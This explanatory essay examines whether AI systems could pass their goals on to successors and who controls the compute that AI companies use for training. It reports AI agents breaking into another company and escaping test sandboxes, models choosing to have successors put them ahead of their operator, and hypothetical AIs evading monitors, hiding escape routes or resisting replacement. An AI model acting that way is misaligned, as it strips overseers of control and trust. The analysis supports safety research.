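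Outsiders have counted people and publications instead of compute. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, suggests that everyone working on AI safety might fit on one transatlantic flight. *How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety?* uses an AI model to classify the titles of papers and blog posts from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Neither measure is a good guide to compute, because one training run can use more chips than the research behind hundreds of papers, and companies choose what to publish.

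Even a small share of OpenAI's compute would now be a large amount. Its president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. One per cent of that is $500 million, slightly more than the estimated cost of Grok 4's final training run. It would pay for a very large number of experiments like Chen and colleagues', but perhaps only one at the scale McAleer has in mind.

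## Could an AI with enough compute pass its own goals on to its successor?

An AI would need chips to give a successor its own goals using these alignment methods. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) describes asking an AI system, as an ordinary user, to train the largest language model it could from scratch. The AI did so after one short request, and when he asked for improvements it tried many, apparently with some success. The new model was far weaker than the AI that had trained it, which didn't surprise Conitzer because the AI could only train a small model there. A data centre would remove that limit, but it's less clear that it would also let the AI control the new model's goals.

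### The case that a better designer would solve the problem

On one view, compute is the main thing an AI would lack if it tried to pass its goals on to its successor. An AI that can build something much more capable than itself is presumably at least as good at AI design as the best human researchers. It would also have a strong reason to be careful, because a more capable successor with different goals could turn against it. Using ten times as much compute on checking might therefore be worthwhile, and if the AI found a method that worked for any successor, it would have to do most of the work only once.

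*Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, suggests two ways an AI might become able to pass its goals on to a successor. It might come to understand its own weights well enough to edit them, or design a new kind of AI that is much easier to understand. Either would give it far more control over a successor's goals than today's training methods offer.

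An AI with enough compute might still fail to pass on its goals. If it has goals its developer never intended, the developer failed to align it despite having the weights, the checkpoints, a large staff and freedom to run any test. The AI would face much the same problem with its successor, probably with less compute and fewer chances to see how its attempts turned out. If it had to work in secret, it would also have to disguise its experiments. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 avoids most of this difficulty because its official job is to align Agent-5, but an AI with a different job wouldn't have that cover.

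Being an AI may help less than it seems to in aligning a successor. A neural network can pursue a goal without knowing which of its weights produce it, just as people can want something without knowing which of their neurons produce the desire. The AI may also have to repeat the work of alignment for each successor, because a method that works on one design may fail on the next, and each successor is harder to check than the last because it is more capable.

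### Does the AI's own existence show that it can be done?

One reply to this objection is that training has already produced a system with the AI's goals, the AI itself, while its developer may never have seen a model with exactly the goals the developer wants. If the developer trains the next model in a similar way, similar goals might appear without any effort by the AI.

How much this helps depends on where the goals came from. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an essay adapted from a document for Anthropic staff, describes how training on long tasks such as running a business would reward a model for gathering resources and influence, so several successive models might learn to seek them. A strange goal that arose by accident in one training run would be much less likely to recur.

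Even if a successor has the same kind of goal as its predecessor, the two may not want the same outcome. Two AIs that each want resources for themselves are rivals. Similarly, if an AI wants to receive pleasant inputs, a successor with that preference would want them for itself and would have no reason to provide them to its predecessor.

The reply also assumes that similar training gives similar goals. *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib, 2024) disputes this. Salib, a law professor, imagines a developer rewarding an AI for making paper clips. During training, the AI makes them by bending metal and comes to value bending. It then trains a more capable successor with the same reward, but the successor discovers that casting paper clips is more efficient and comes to value casting. The successor is better by the developer's measure, but the first AI has failed to pass on its goal, and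 that failure may be dangerous to it.

Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. A model learns to pursue something that coincided with reward in training, and keeps pursuing it when it no longer leads to reward. Salib cites an experiment in which an AI was rewarded for opening chests, each of which used up a key. Chests always outnumbered keys in training, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When researchers gave the AI twice as many keys as chests, it still collected all the keys before opening the last chest.

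The AI could easily copy the reward to a successor, because the reward is a piece of code. Its actual goals are spread across billions of weights, and copying them deliberately would require interpretability tools that nobody has yet. So the AI's existence shows that training can produce such goals, but not that the AI could choose a goal and reliably put it into another model.

A successor is therefore most likely to keep the AI's goals if it is a fine-tuned copy, which takes the least compute to make, and least likely if it is a model pretrained from scratch, which takes the most. If this reasoning is right, an AI that gains a lot of compute can build stronger successors, but their goals are the hardest for it to predict.

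### Can traits pass through training data unnoticed?

An AI that couldn't openly train a successor on its goals might try to hide them in the training data. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning, which seemed to make this possible. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), Nief, Fu and colleagues describe the original experiments and their own attempts to find out when the effect occurs.

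Cloud and colleagues told a "teacher" model to love cats, then had it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They kept only the outputs that consisted entirely of correctly formatted numbers, fine-tuned a "student" model on them, and asked the student about its favourite animal. The student often said it was the cat, although its fine-tuning data included neither the instruction nor any text about animals. The effect appeared reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, but only for a few animals in a small Qwen model.

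Nief and colleagues trained their students on 10,000 examples at a time, mostly with LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning. LoRA leaves the original weights W<sub>0</sub> fixed and learns a correction to them:

W = W<sub>0</sub> + (α/r)BA

B and A are two small matrices, α sets the strength of the correction, and the rank r limits how complex the correction can be. Preferences transferred most strongly at intermediate ranks, 8 for cats and 64 for eagles. A preference for dolphins didn't transfer at any rank. The effect disappeared with full fine-tuning, which adjusts all the weights.

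The transfer also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation. The original Qwen model named wolves in 8.9 per cent of its answers. After fine-tuning with Qwen's usual prompt on numbers from a teacher model that loved wolves, the figure reached 50 per cent when the test used the same prompt, but never rose above 20 per cent when the test prompt told the model it was ChatGPT. When the researchers used the ChatGPT prompt for both fine-tuning and testing, the figure reached 98 per cent. It fell to 1 per cent or less when they tested that model with the Qwen prompt instead.

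This would be a poor way for an AI to pass on its goals. A developer that adjusts all of a successor's weights would probably remove the effect, and changing the prompt could too. A fondness for wolves is also much simpler than a goal that has to guide a system through months of work. But Nief and colleagues studied small open-weight models, and OpenAI doesn't reveal how its fine-tuning service works, so their explanation may not cover the results for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. An AI also has no need to hide anything in the training data if nobody checks it.

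### A chain of small steps

In the hopeful case, the first AI in the chain is aligned to its developer. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, an essay replying to Yudkowsky and Soares, argues that each AI only has to align a slightly better successor, not a vastly more capable one, and that successor then does the same. As the systems become harder to check, the AIs checking them also become more capable.

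The first system needn't be perfectly aligned. Suppose developers can trust an AI with research tasks that would take a human expert 12 months, and they ask it to build a system they can trust with 24-month tasks. The first AI could have many copies of itself grade the stronger system's work, or test that system with questions about past events while withholding the answers. The essay describes a "basin of instruction following", in which a system that follows instructions reasonably well builds one that follows them better. It acknowledges that the first capable agents might already be scheming, in which case the chain would start with a misaligned system.

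Readers of the essay objected that this argument assumes most of its conclusion. Somebody would still have to judge whether each system's alignment research was right, which raises the difficulty that Bowkis and colleagues describe.

Conitzer objects to handing alignment research over to AI completely. If people build an AI to do all further alignment research, he argues, then building that AI is the last alignment research they do, and they have to get it right without knowing what they are preparing for. He saw this difficulty at a meeting held by FAR.AI, a safety organisation, in October 2026, where his working group had to list the conditions under which starting recursive self-improvement would make sense. Suggestions ranged from fixing security holes in software to making sure the AI wouldn't take over most of the universe with space probes. He thinks some people were imagining a stronger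 version of today's AI, others an AI that acts in the physical world for reasons people can follow, and others an AI whose thinking people can't understand. People couldn't give useful feedback to that last kind of AI, even if it asked for it.

The same chain would serve an AI that wanted to pass on goals its developer never intended. Either way, small errors could add up. Suppose each system has a 95 per cent chance of passing on its goals intact. If the errors are independent and nobody corrects them, the chance that the goals survive ten steps is

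0.95<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.60

To keep it at 95 per cent over ten steps, each step would have to succeed about 99.5 per cent of the time.

Errors probably wouldn't be independent, because each system is likely to reuse its predecessor's method. In the extreme case, the method has a 5 per cent chance of being flawed and failing at the first step, and otherwise it always works. The goals then have a 95 per cent chance of surviving all ten steps. But the steps may get harder as the systems become more capable. If the chance of success starts at 95 per cent and falls by one percentage point per step, the goals have only a 37 per cent chance of surviving all ten.

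Extra compute could help a lot by letting the AI retrain successors that fail tests of their goals. Suppose each attempt, including each retraining, has a 95 per cent chance of success, and the tests catch 80 per cent of failures and never reject a good successor. The goals then survive ten steps about 90 per cent of the time, with roughly 4 per cent more training runs. This works only if the tests still catch failures in later successors, which might recognise that they are being tested.

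The AI also has to find the error before the successor takes over. Salib makes this point about an AI that improves itself gradually and plans to undo any change to its goals. Once its goals have changed, it will want to keep the new ones, so it would have to foresee the change and stop just before it. That would probably require it to understand its own weights very well.

### Would an uncertain AI build a successor at all?

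Because of these difficulties, Salib thinks many AIs would choose not to improve themselves. A more capable AI threatens its less capable maker for the same reasons that it threatens people, and a sensible AI would notice this. Its response depends on the order in which it gains the abilities to improve itself, recognise the danger, and align the result. If it recognises the danger before it can align a successor, it stops improving itself until it has solved alignment, but if it learns to align successors first, it has no reason to stop.

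Salib expects recognising the danger to be easiest for AIs, since people did so long before they could build such systems, and alignment to be hardest. He therefore predicts that AI progress will level off for a time at about human ability, "at least if AIs have their way".

Suppose an AI values a successor with its goals at 1 and a successor with other goals at 0, and expects to achieve a value of s if it builds no successor. It should build one only if p, its chance of aligning the successor, is greater than s. An AI that expects to achieve 0.7 alone shouldn't accept the 60 per cent chance in the ten-step example. But if an AI's developer is about to replace it, s may be close to zero, and even a 10 per cent chance of passing on its goals would be worth taking.

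The main weakness in Salib's argument as a prediction is that AI companies want better models and will train them whether or not the current model approves. The AI may only be choosing between a successor it has influenced and one it hasn't, in which case most AIs would prefer to take part in the training. A model that refused or argued against the project could slow it down, but the company could retrain the model or use another one.

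An AI could also become more powerful with little of this risk by running faster or running more copies of itself, without changing its weights. Salib replies that copies may have conflicting goals. If an AI's goal is to bend as much metal as possible itself, a copy with the same goal is a competitor. He argues that training tends to produce goals of this kind because it rewards a model for what the model itself does. He accepts that better hardware is a fairly low-risk improvement, though a large increase in speed might still change an AI's priorities. A cautious AI with plenty of chips might therefore use them mostly for inference and put off training a successor.

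*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues, contrary to Salib, that AIs that can improve themselves probably will, because greater intelligence helps with almost any goal. Even if most AIs held back, one that hadn't noticed the danger, or didn't care about keeping its goals, could go ahead. Salib thinks the reluctant AIs might prevent this by working together, which he expects AIs to find easier than people do.

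Conitzer's game-theoretic model suggests when that would be hard. In it, two players, such as companies or countries, each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement. A player who starts gains 1, but each start causes expected damage r to both players. If r is between ½ and 1, they face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by starting whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither started. If r is above 1, starting leaves a player worse off whatever the other does.

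The result changes if the danger comes from the technology itself, so that two attempts are no more dangerous than one. With r at 1.5, each player should hold back if the other does, but should start if the other starts, because the damage will happen anyway. Reluctant AIs might face the same problem. Each could have good reason not to build a successor but still build one because it expects a rival to.

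### What models choose when asked about a successor

*The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models* (Hao and Ho, 2026) provides some evidence about current models. It fine-tuned five open-weight models to hold different views of what "I" refers to: the model's weights, the running instance, the model family, its goal or its preferences. Each version was trained on 1,200 questions and answers, such as "you end when that tensor no longer exists anywhere". The answers contained no wishes, plans or value judgements.

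Hao and Ho then told each model that it had developed a more capable successor at its operator's request and would soon retire, with a backup kept. In this scenario, the successor did not yet have goals, preferences or an idea of itself. The model could train it to see itself as the model's continuation, as a separate individual that puts the model's instructions before the operator's, or as a separate individual that follows the operator. The table shows the average across the five models, each of which answered 192 times per version.

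| What "I" refers to | Continuation | Puts the model first | Follows the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original models | 4% | 0% | 96% |
| Weights | 11% | 4% | 85% |
| Running instance | 10% | 4% | 86% |
| Model family | 48% | 8% | 43% |
| Goal | 44% | 10% | 46% |
| Preferences | 43% | 17% | 41% |

The change is large where a successor could count as the same "I". A new model can belong to the same family or have the same goal, but it can't have the same weights or be the same running process. All five models showed this pattern, but to different degrees. For example, among the versions that identified with their goal, the share choosing continuation ranged from 29 to 57 per cent.

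In another scenario, the models chose the successor's training examples and could devote half of them to one view of the self. They favoured their own view in 67 to 88 per cent of answers. Hao and Ho also asked whether the successor should keep the attribute the model identified with. The versions that identified with family, goal or preferences kept it 94 to 98 per cent of the time, and usually trained the successor to identify with it too.

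Hao and Ho conclude that these models use their influence to reproduce themselves, but some of their results suggest a simpler explanation. The original models also kept their preferences in 98 per cent of answers. When three of the models configured a successor for an unrelated system, the fine-tuned versions mostly kept that system's attribute too, which looks more like a habit of leaving things as they are. A model that has just learned 1,200 answers about what a self is may also recommend that view to a successor simply because it treats it as correct.

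Hao and Ho also describe choosing continuation as going against the operator's instruction. In the scenario, though, the operator asks for a successor, and the model is told that it is deciding how to configure that successor. It has no instruction to choose the option that follows the operator. A continuation might also follow the operator, since that option covers only how the successor sees itself.

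The experiment is weak evidence of how models would behave in real training. The models answered a single message by choosing from a list, with no tools, chips or access to any weights. None of the successor scenarios let them refuse to build one, so the results don't test Salib's prediction. Hao and Ho used LoRA and a single random seed, and they don't know whether the effects would survive full fine-tuning or further training. A more informative test would be to give such a model control of a small but real training run, ask it for a successor that follows the operator, and then examine the successor's goals.

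## Who decides what the compute inside AI companies is used for?

An AI system can help train a successor to the leading models only if it is used at a company with enough chips, and few companies have enough. OpenAI expected to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, more than 200 times what either MiniMax or Z.ai, two Chinese developers, disclosed spending on research and development. The comparison is inexact because OpenAI's figure covers a later period and includes the cost of serving customers.

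Newcomers would struggle to catch up because the world's AI computing capacity is growing so fast. *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (Lermen, 2026) cites an estimate that it has doubled every seven months since 2022. At that rate, a company has to more than triple its capacity each year to keep its share. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its initial public offering on the Nasdaq in November 2026, the largest in history according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026).

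The AI systems with enough access to this compute to help train and align their successors are therefore the ones that a small group of developers use for their own research. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Even within these companies, most running copies of a model have no part in training the next one.

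In August 2026, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time on its most-used internal platform alone. At OpenAI, agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day worked by humans in the research organisation, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). The median researcher there used more than $600 of inference a day at customer prices, and the top 10% used more than $7,000. At $2 per chip-hour, $600 would rent a dozen H100s for a day.

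### From an idea to a training run

According to OpenAI, people still choose the direction of its research, pick which findings to follow up, and make the final decision on whether to scale up, pause or release a system. To find out what the agents do, the company sorted their output into Epoch AI's six phases of AI research: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating.

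In January 2026, the agents mostly wrote code for research and infrastructure. By August they were producing more in every phase, with notable increases in technical help and in monitoring training runs. High-level planning was still a minimal share of their output. But the amount of text is a poor measure of their influence over planning, because it can take one sentence to recommend giving a project most of the chips, while the code for that project runs to thousands of lines.

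The number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached its highest level since tracking began in January 2025. The company also had much more compute by then, so agents may not account for the whole increase. Agents have clearly taken over some of the troubleshooting. Several teams that used to hold office hours for colleagues with broken experiments saw attendance fall, and one stopped holding them. Longer tasks still need people. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention.

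Claude writes more than 80 per cent of the code that passes review and enters Anthropic's systems, and human review has become the constraint, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor* reports that an automated Claude reviewer now checks every proposed change. One copy of Claude can therefore write a change to the training code and another can check it. People are still better than Claude at choosing which problems are worth solving, a skill that Anthropic calls research taste.

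In its accounts from August and September, OpenAI doesn't name the person or committee that approves a large run, or say what evidence they need. It gives much more detail about stopping one. If the monitoring system detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The rule is sensible because a run stops when people are unsure about it. But the teams may never look at a run unless the monitoring system alerts them.

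### What it means that Claude "leads" a quarter of the work

In September 2026, Anthropic published the R&D Automation Index, which measures how much of the company's AI research and development Claude does. The index rates each kind of work on a scale from Epoch AI, from AL0, where AI has no part, to AL5, where AI does the work without any human involvement. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the levels that matter most at present. At AL3, AI "collaborates" by doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, AI "leads" and can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

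Of the work Anthropic measured, Claude led 26 per cent in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent was at AL3 or above, so collaboration accounted for roughly two-thirds. Claude wasn't fully autonomous in any of the work. Full autonomy would require it to identify a problem, decide what to do about it, develop and test a solution, and put it into use, all without human help.

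"Leads" therefore describes how Claude carries out a task after somebody has assigned it. The index measures work rather than compute, so Claude could lead a quarter of the tasks without deciding what any large training run is for. It could also have more influence while leading a much smaller share, if that share included choosing which experiments to scale up.

The ratings need some caution because Anthropic's own models made them from internal records such as Slack messages. The company acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work and the lack of a standard method, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026). A model might mistake a confident progress report for finished work. If this bias were constant, it would affect the level more than the trend, and the rise from under 1 per cent is large. But staff may also have changed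 how they record their work as they began to use more agents, which could affect the trend.

In an outside review, METR (2026) examined the section on automated research in Anthropic's earlier risk report, from February, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. The report relied partly on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions. METR also criticised Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it. For the same reason, the absence of fully autonomous work in the index doesn't show that Claude's influence is small.

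Other companies reveal even less. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, from a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the evidence on automated AI research as depending almost entirely on patchy, voluntary disclosures. Cunningham and colleagues list how research spending is divided between people, data, experiments and inference as one of the biggest unknowns. Anthropic did publish one figure, that safety used about 6 per cent of its AI research compute in a single week of July. According to Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, the company also plans to give independent evaluators roughly the same access as its staff so that outsiders can check more of what it does.

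### How people can approve everything and decide little

Lermen argues that people will be unable to follow automated research because there will be too much to read. He imagines 10,000 agents that each produce 1,000 tokens a second, or about a trillion tokens a day in total. A thousand people reading full time at 250 words a minute would get through about 100 million words a day, so the agents would write roughly 10,000 times as much as the people could read. If the number of agents grows with the world's AI compute, the ratio would reach about a million by 2030.

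The estimate assumes very fast agents that rarely wait for anything. At a tenth of the speed, they would still write 1,000 times as much as the people could read. The people would therefore need summaries, which Lermen expects another AI to write. He adds that people who supervise a reliable automated process tend to stop checking it carefully after the first few rounds.

Anthropic's monitoring already works at this scale. One system checks every action by an agent before it happens, and in August it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. A second system checks the agents' transcripts afterwards. It flags about 100,000 a week, or one or two in every thousand, and automated systems choose around 50 of those to pass on to people. People therefore see roughly one in every one to two million transcripts through this system, though staff see more in total because they also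 read the work of agents they use themselves.

The same could happen with research decisions. Suppose agents run 1,000 small experiments and recommend ten ideas for a larger test, and a research lead picks three. The lead has approved every large job, but the agents have rejected 990 ideas that the lead never saw. If the agents favoured ideas that would make the successor more like themselves, all ten recommendations could still look reasonable.

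The lead can catch this without reading everything. If 10 per cent of the agents' rejections were wrong, a random sample of 30 rejections would have a 96 per cent chance of including at least one mistake. Sampling takes little effort even when the agents produce a great deal, which makes Lermen's ratio less alarming than it sounds. But the lead still has to recognise a wrongly rejected idea, and that gets harder as the agents become better researchers than the lead.

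Deferring to the agents may also be reasonable, so control can pass to them without anyone deciding to hand it over. In the comparison that Cunningham and colleagues cite, Claude Mythos Preview already chose better than Anthropic's researchers more often than not. A lead who overruled such a model whenever they disagreed would often make the research worse, and a competitor whose staff deferred more might move faster.

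Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic expects the pace of AI progress to depend almost entirely on available compute if models become able to improve themselves without help, while people move into oversight and verification. People would still have the authority to stop a run, but they would depend on AI systems to identify when they should.

### The pauses of 2026

A company can still take compute away from its AI systems, no matter how much its staff rely on them. OpenAI and Anthropic both withheld compute from training in 2026.

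| Developer and start | What stopped | How long | Reason | What continued or resumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | Reinforcement learning (RL) on the latest models intended for deployment | Two weeks | Its agents had broken into another company, Hugging Face | Some research, under stricter controls |
| OpenAI, 7 August | Work on its Astra model outside high-security environments | Until each job met the new standard | Early evidence of critical hacking ability | RL on other models |
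| OpenAI, September | RL and internal use of its most advanced models | 11 days, until 1 October | A research model had gained limited internet access | Security tests by AI agents; then RL and internal use |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, until January 2027 | To improve the security of the weights and alignment | Smaller-scale research |

The decisions took effect and disrupted OpenAI's training. After the July attack, the company temporarily shut down a service that its training runs depended on and restored it with many more restrictions. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the training OpenAI paused in September resumed on 1 October, though the company didn't announce this until 23 October.

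But stopping work on one model doesn't leave its chips idle. In the week after OpenAI restricted Astra on 7 August, the chips allocated to models of that class fell by 59.2 per cent, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2 per cent, which offset about 85 per cent of the decline. These figures imply that Astra's share of the RL compute in OpenAI's analysis fell from about a quarter to about a tenth that week, while the total fell by only about 2 per cent.

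The pauses are good evidence that people could take compute from the AI systems of 2026. But nothing in OpenAI's accounts suggests that a model tried to prevent a pause, so the pauses are much weaker evidence that people could take compute from a system that resisted. Lermen worries that a strongly superhuman system could misrepresent its intentions and block its own replacement, and that returning to an earlier model, retraining or pausing might then no longer work.

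Owners also have to notice a problem before they can respond to it. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, tested OpenAI's internal systems earlier in 2026 and found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI told them that it had fixed every flaw affecting the safeguards it uses in practice, but the two organisations had not verified this.

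AI systems also played a part in the decision to resume training. During the September pause, OpenAI used teams of agents to look for ways out of its restricted research environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the agents escaped some of these environments, reached the live internet and communicated across barriers meant to isolate them. OpenAI fixed the faults before it restarted training, and said the tests had found no route to the internet that agents could easily use without its monitors noticing. That is reassuring only if the agents searched as hard as they could. An AI that wanted a way out later would have a reason not to report one, though these agents did report many serious flaws.

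### How long will a company hold back its best researcher?

Competition makes it harder for owners to use their power over the chips. In June, Anthropic argued that a pause by one company would only change who leads, as The Next Web reports. But five months later it delayed its own pretraining, though no incident had forced it to, and Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. A pause will probably set a company back further as AI does more of the research, because a company that stops its agents then loses most of its research capacity. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, accepts that control of a model depends partly on whether its developer is willing, or required, to hold it back when something looks wrong.

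Anthropic is also trying out a rule that for 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research meant to make the next generation more capable. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), a Japanese report on the essay, adds that the model may do security and safety research during this period if Anthropic has found it safe to use internally. The delay gives human researchers time to study the model before it starts to influence its successor. Anthropic has also begun to require compute clusters with tightly restricted access for training and running its most sensitive models.

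If a company finished such a model every six months, the two-week rule would keep its newest model out of capability research for only about 8 per cent of the time, and the previous model could continue that work. Amodei wants a law requiring 60 to 90 days, which would raise that share to between a third and a half. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) attributes the shorter trial to pressure from competitors and investors. Amodei has said that Anthropic may lengthen it.

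His proposals would also take some of these decisions away from the companies. Developers would have to assess the risks before training a new frontier model or using it internally, and a public authority could block either step if the risks were unacceptable. At present, a company that pauses its training can end the pause whenever it judges its safeguards good enough.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, sees Amodei's essay as a step in the right direction but thinks it doesn't go nearly far enough. Amodei considers a complete halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable. Lifland wants a pause in AI research as soon as possible, followed by an attempt to negotiate an international slowdown. He expects that making the risks very small will take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. If he is right, no American company or regulator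 could hold back training for long enough without an agreement with Beijing.

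## Could an AI outside the large companies train a successor?

When OpenAI and Anthropic paused training in 2026, they stopped only the models on their own chips. Other people run open-weight models on their own chips, a state or rival company might obtain a closed model's weights, and a copy might one day run without anyone's permission. Any of these AIs could be nearly as capable as those inside the leading companies, but what it could train would depend on the chips it could access.

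### Open-weight models and the people who run them

Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, according to Epoch AI. The gap is 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, about the same as the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

Other measures suggest a longer lag. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated a lag of six to seven months for hacking skills in October 2026. *How far behind are open models* finds that the gap is almost twice as large on private benchmarks as on public ones. Some of that difference may come from how the models are tested, because people who run private benchmarks often use open Chinese models through outside providers, which may serve degraded versions.

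Running a model this good is much easier than training the next one. Training on a token takes about three times as much compute as generating one, so training a model on 15 trillion tokens takes about as much compute as generating 45 trillion tokens with it. A single instance generating 100 tokens a second would take about 14,000 years to produce that many.

The four-month lag is also a measure of the companies that train open-weight models, such as Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai, not of the people who download them. These companies have their own chips and research staff, and they can stop publishing weights whenever they like. Epoch AI lists Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus, for example, as available only through a paid API, not as downloadable weights. If the other developers did the same, users would have only the weights they had already downloaded.

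A user with a few rented chips can fine-tune an open-weight model or distil a small model from it. With the 1,000 chips from the earlier example, the user could also do a lot of new reinforcement learning (RL) on the open-weight model.

Even pretraining a model from scratch is more feasible than the 40-year figure for Grok 4 suggests. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with 5.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, about 1/86 of its estimate for Grok 4. Kimi K2.5 came out in January 2026, six months after Grok 4, and scores about the same on the index. At the chip speed assumed for Grok 4, 1,000 H100s could perform Kimi K2.5's training computation in five and a half months. The comparison probably overstates Kimi K2.5's relative efficiency, since Epoch AI labels its Grok 4 estimate speculative and GPT-5 also needed far less compute than Grok 4.

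But a user who repeated this run would need Moonshot's training data and a recipe that worked the first time. The resulting model would be no better than one that anyone can already download. By April 2026, GPT-5.5 was 10 points ahead of that downloadable model.

### Pooling chips over the internet

Users who can't each afford enough chips could pool the chips they have, but their internet connections would slow training down. Chips normally exchange their results after every training step. In a data centre they do this over very fast cables, but a home connection typically uploads only about 60 megabits a second. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 with this method over home connections would take 5,000 years.

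Developers get around this by making the chips communicate less. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, describe the largest such run so far, by their own account. Each participant trained a separate copy of the model for 30 steps without contacting the others. It then calculated the difference between the old weights and its new ones, kept only the largest 64 of every 4,096 changes, rounded them heavily and uploaded them. It saved most of what it left out for the next round. Everyone then downloaded the others' changes and applied the average:

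θ<sub>new</sub> = θ<sub>old</sub> − α × (Δ<sub>1</sub> + Δ<sub>2</sub> + … + Δ<sub>R</sub>)/R

Here θ stands for the weights, R is the number of participants, Δ<sub>r</sub> is the compressed change from participant r, and α is the step size. Compression alone shrank the data by a factor of more than 146.

Anyone could join, and the system paid contributors through a blockchain, a shared public ledger. Software tested whether a participant's changes improved the model before including them. But participants used data-centre hardware rather than home computers. Import AI's *ImportAI 449* (2026) counts about 20 participants, each with eight B200s, a recent Nvidia chip.

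The table compares this run with two earlier ones, INTELLECT-1 by Prime Intellect and Consilience 40B by Nous Research. The compute figures follow the rule of six operations per parameter per token.

| Model | Date | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | How many times more Grok 4 used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10<sup>22</sup> | 8,300 |
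| Consilience 40B | 2025 | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 1,700 |
| Covenant-72B | March 2026 | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 1,050 |

0G Labs (2026) disputes the record and claims to have trained a model with 107 billion parameters in July 2025. The number of parameters alone doesn't show how much compute the run took, because compute also depends on the number of training tokens. 0G Labs said in the same press release that it was retraining the model in public and would publish the weights when it finished.

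Covenant-72B is a real improvement on its predecessors. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the earlier Consilience 40B scores 24 per cent, about what guessing would achieve. Nous Research's *The Next Phase of Psyche* treats the Consilience run as proof that training over the internet works, and turns to making useful models. Covenant-72B scores 67 per cent, slightly more than LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta trained in a data centre on nearly twice as many tokens. But LLaMA-2 dates from 2023, and Import AI compares Covenant-72B to a model that people would have been pleased to use in 2023 or 2024.

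The largest training runs conducted over the internet have grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI, compared with fivefold for frontier training. If both trends continued, internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doesn't expect slow connections to prevent this, though they waste some compute. Splitting a run across eight groups of chips instead of one has the same effect as losing a third of the compute. If that trend held up to 10,000 groups, a run would need six times as much compute as in a data centre.

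Epoch AI is more doubtful that anyone could gather enough chips. The largest volunteer computing project, Folding@home, simulated proteins on people's home computers. At its peak speed, it could have performed about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in 100 days, or 4 per cent of Grok 4's training compute. Bitcoin's network is worth about $30 billion, and the same money spent on AI chips would allow a training run of 3 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, six times Grok 4's. But people bought Bitcoin machines expecting to profit, and a training project would have to offer something similar. Epoch AI concludes that internet training will not reach the frontier this decade. Brukhman (2026), in *You Don’t Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race*, is more optimistic and treats internet training as a third competitor alongside the United States and China.

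RL is easier to distribute over the internet than pretraining. Machines that generate attempts at a task can use weights that are a few steps out of date, so they don't have to wait for one another. For INTELLECT-2, Prime Intellect used more than 800 of these machines to train an existing 32-billion-parameter model with RL. These machines supplied four times as much compute as the ones that updated the weights. An AI could therefore train a successor with new RL even if its chips were scattered across many places.

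Splitting up a run also makes it harder to regulate. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) points out that governments can easily detect training in a single large data centre, and that few organisations own one. However, training would be hard to hide in a public project like Covenant-72B, because strangers can join and inspect everyone's contributions.

### A closed model with a new host

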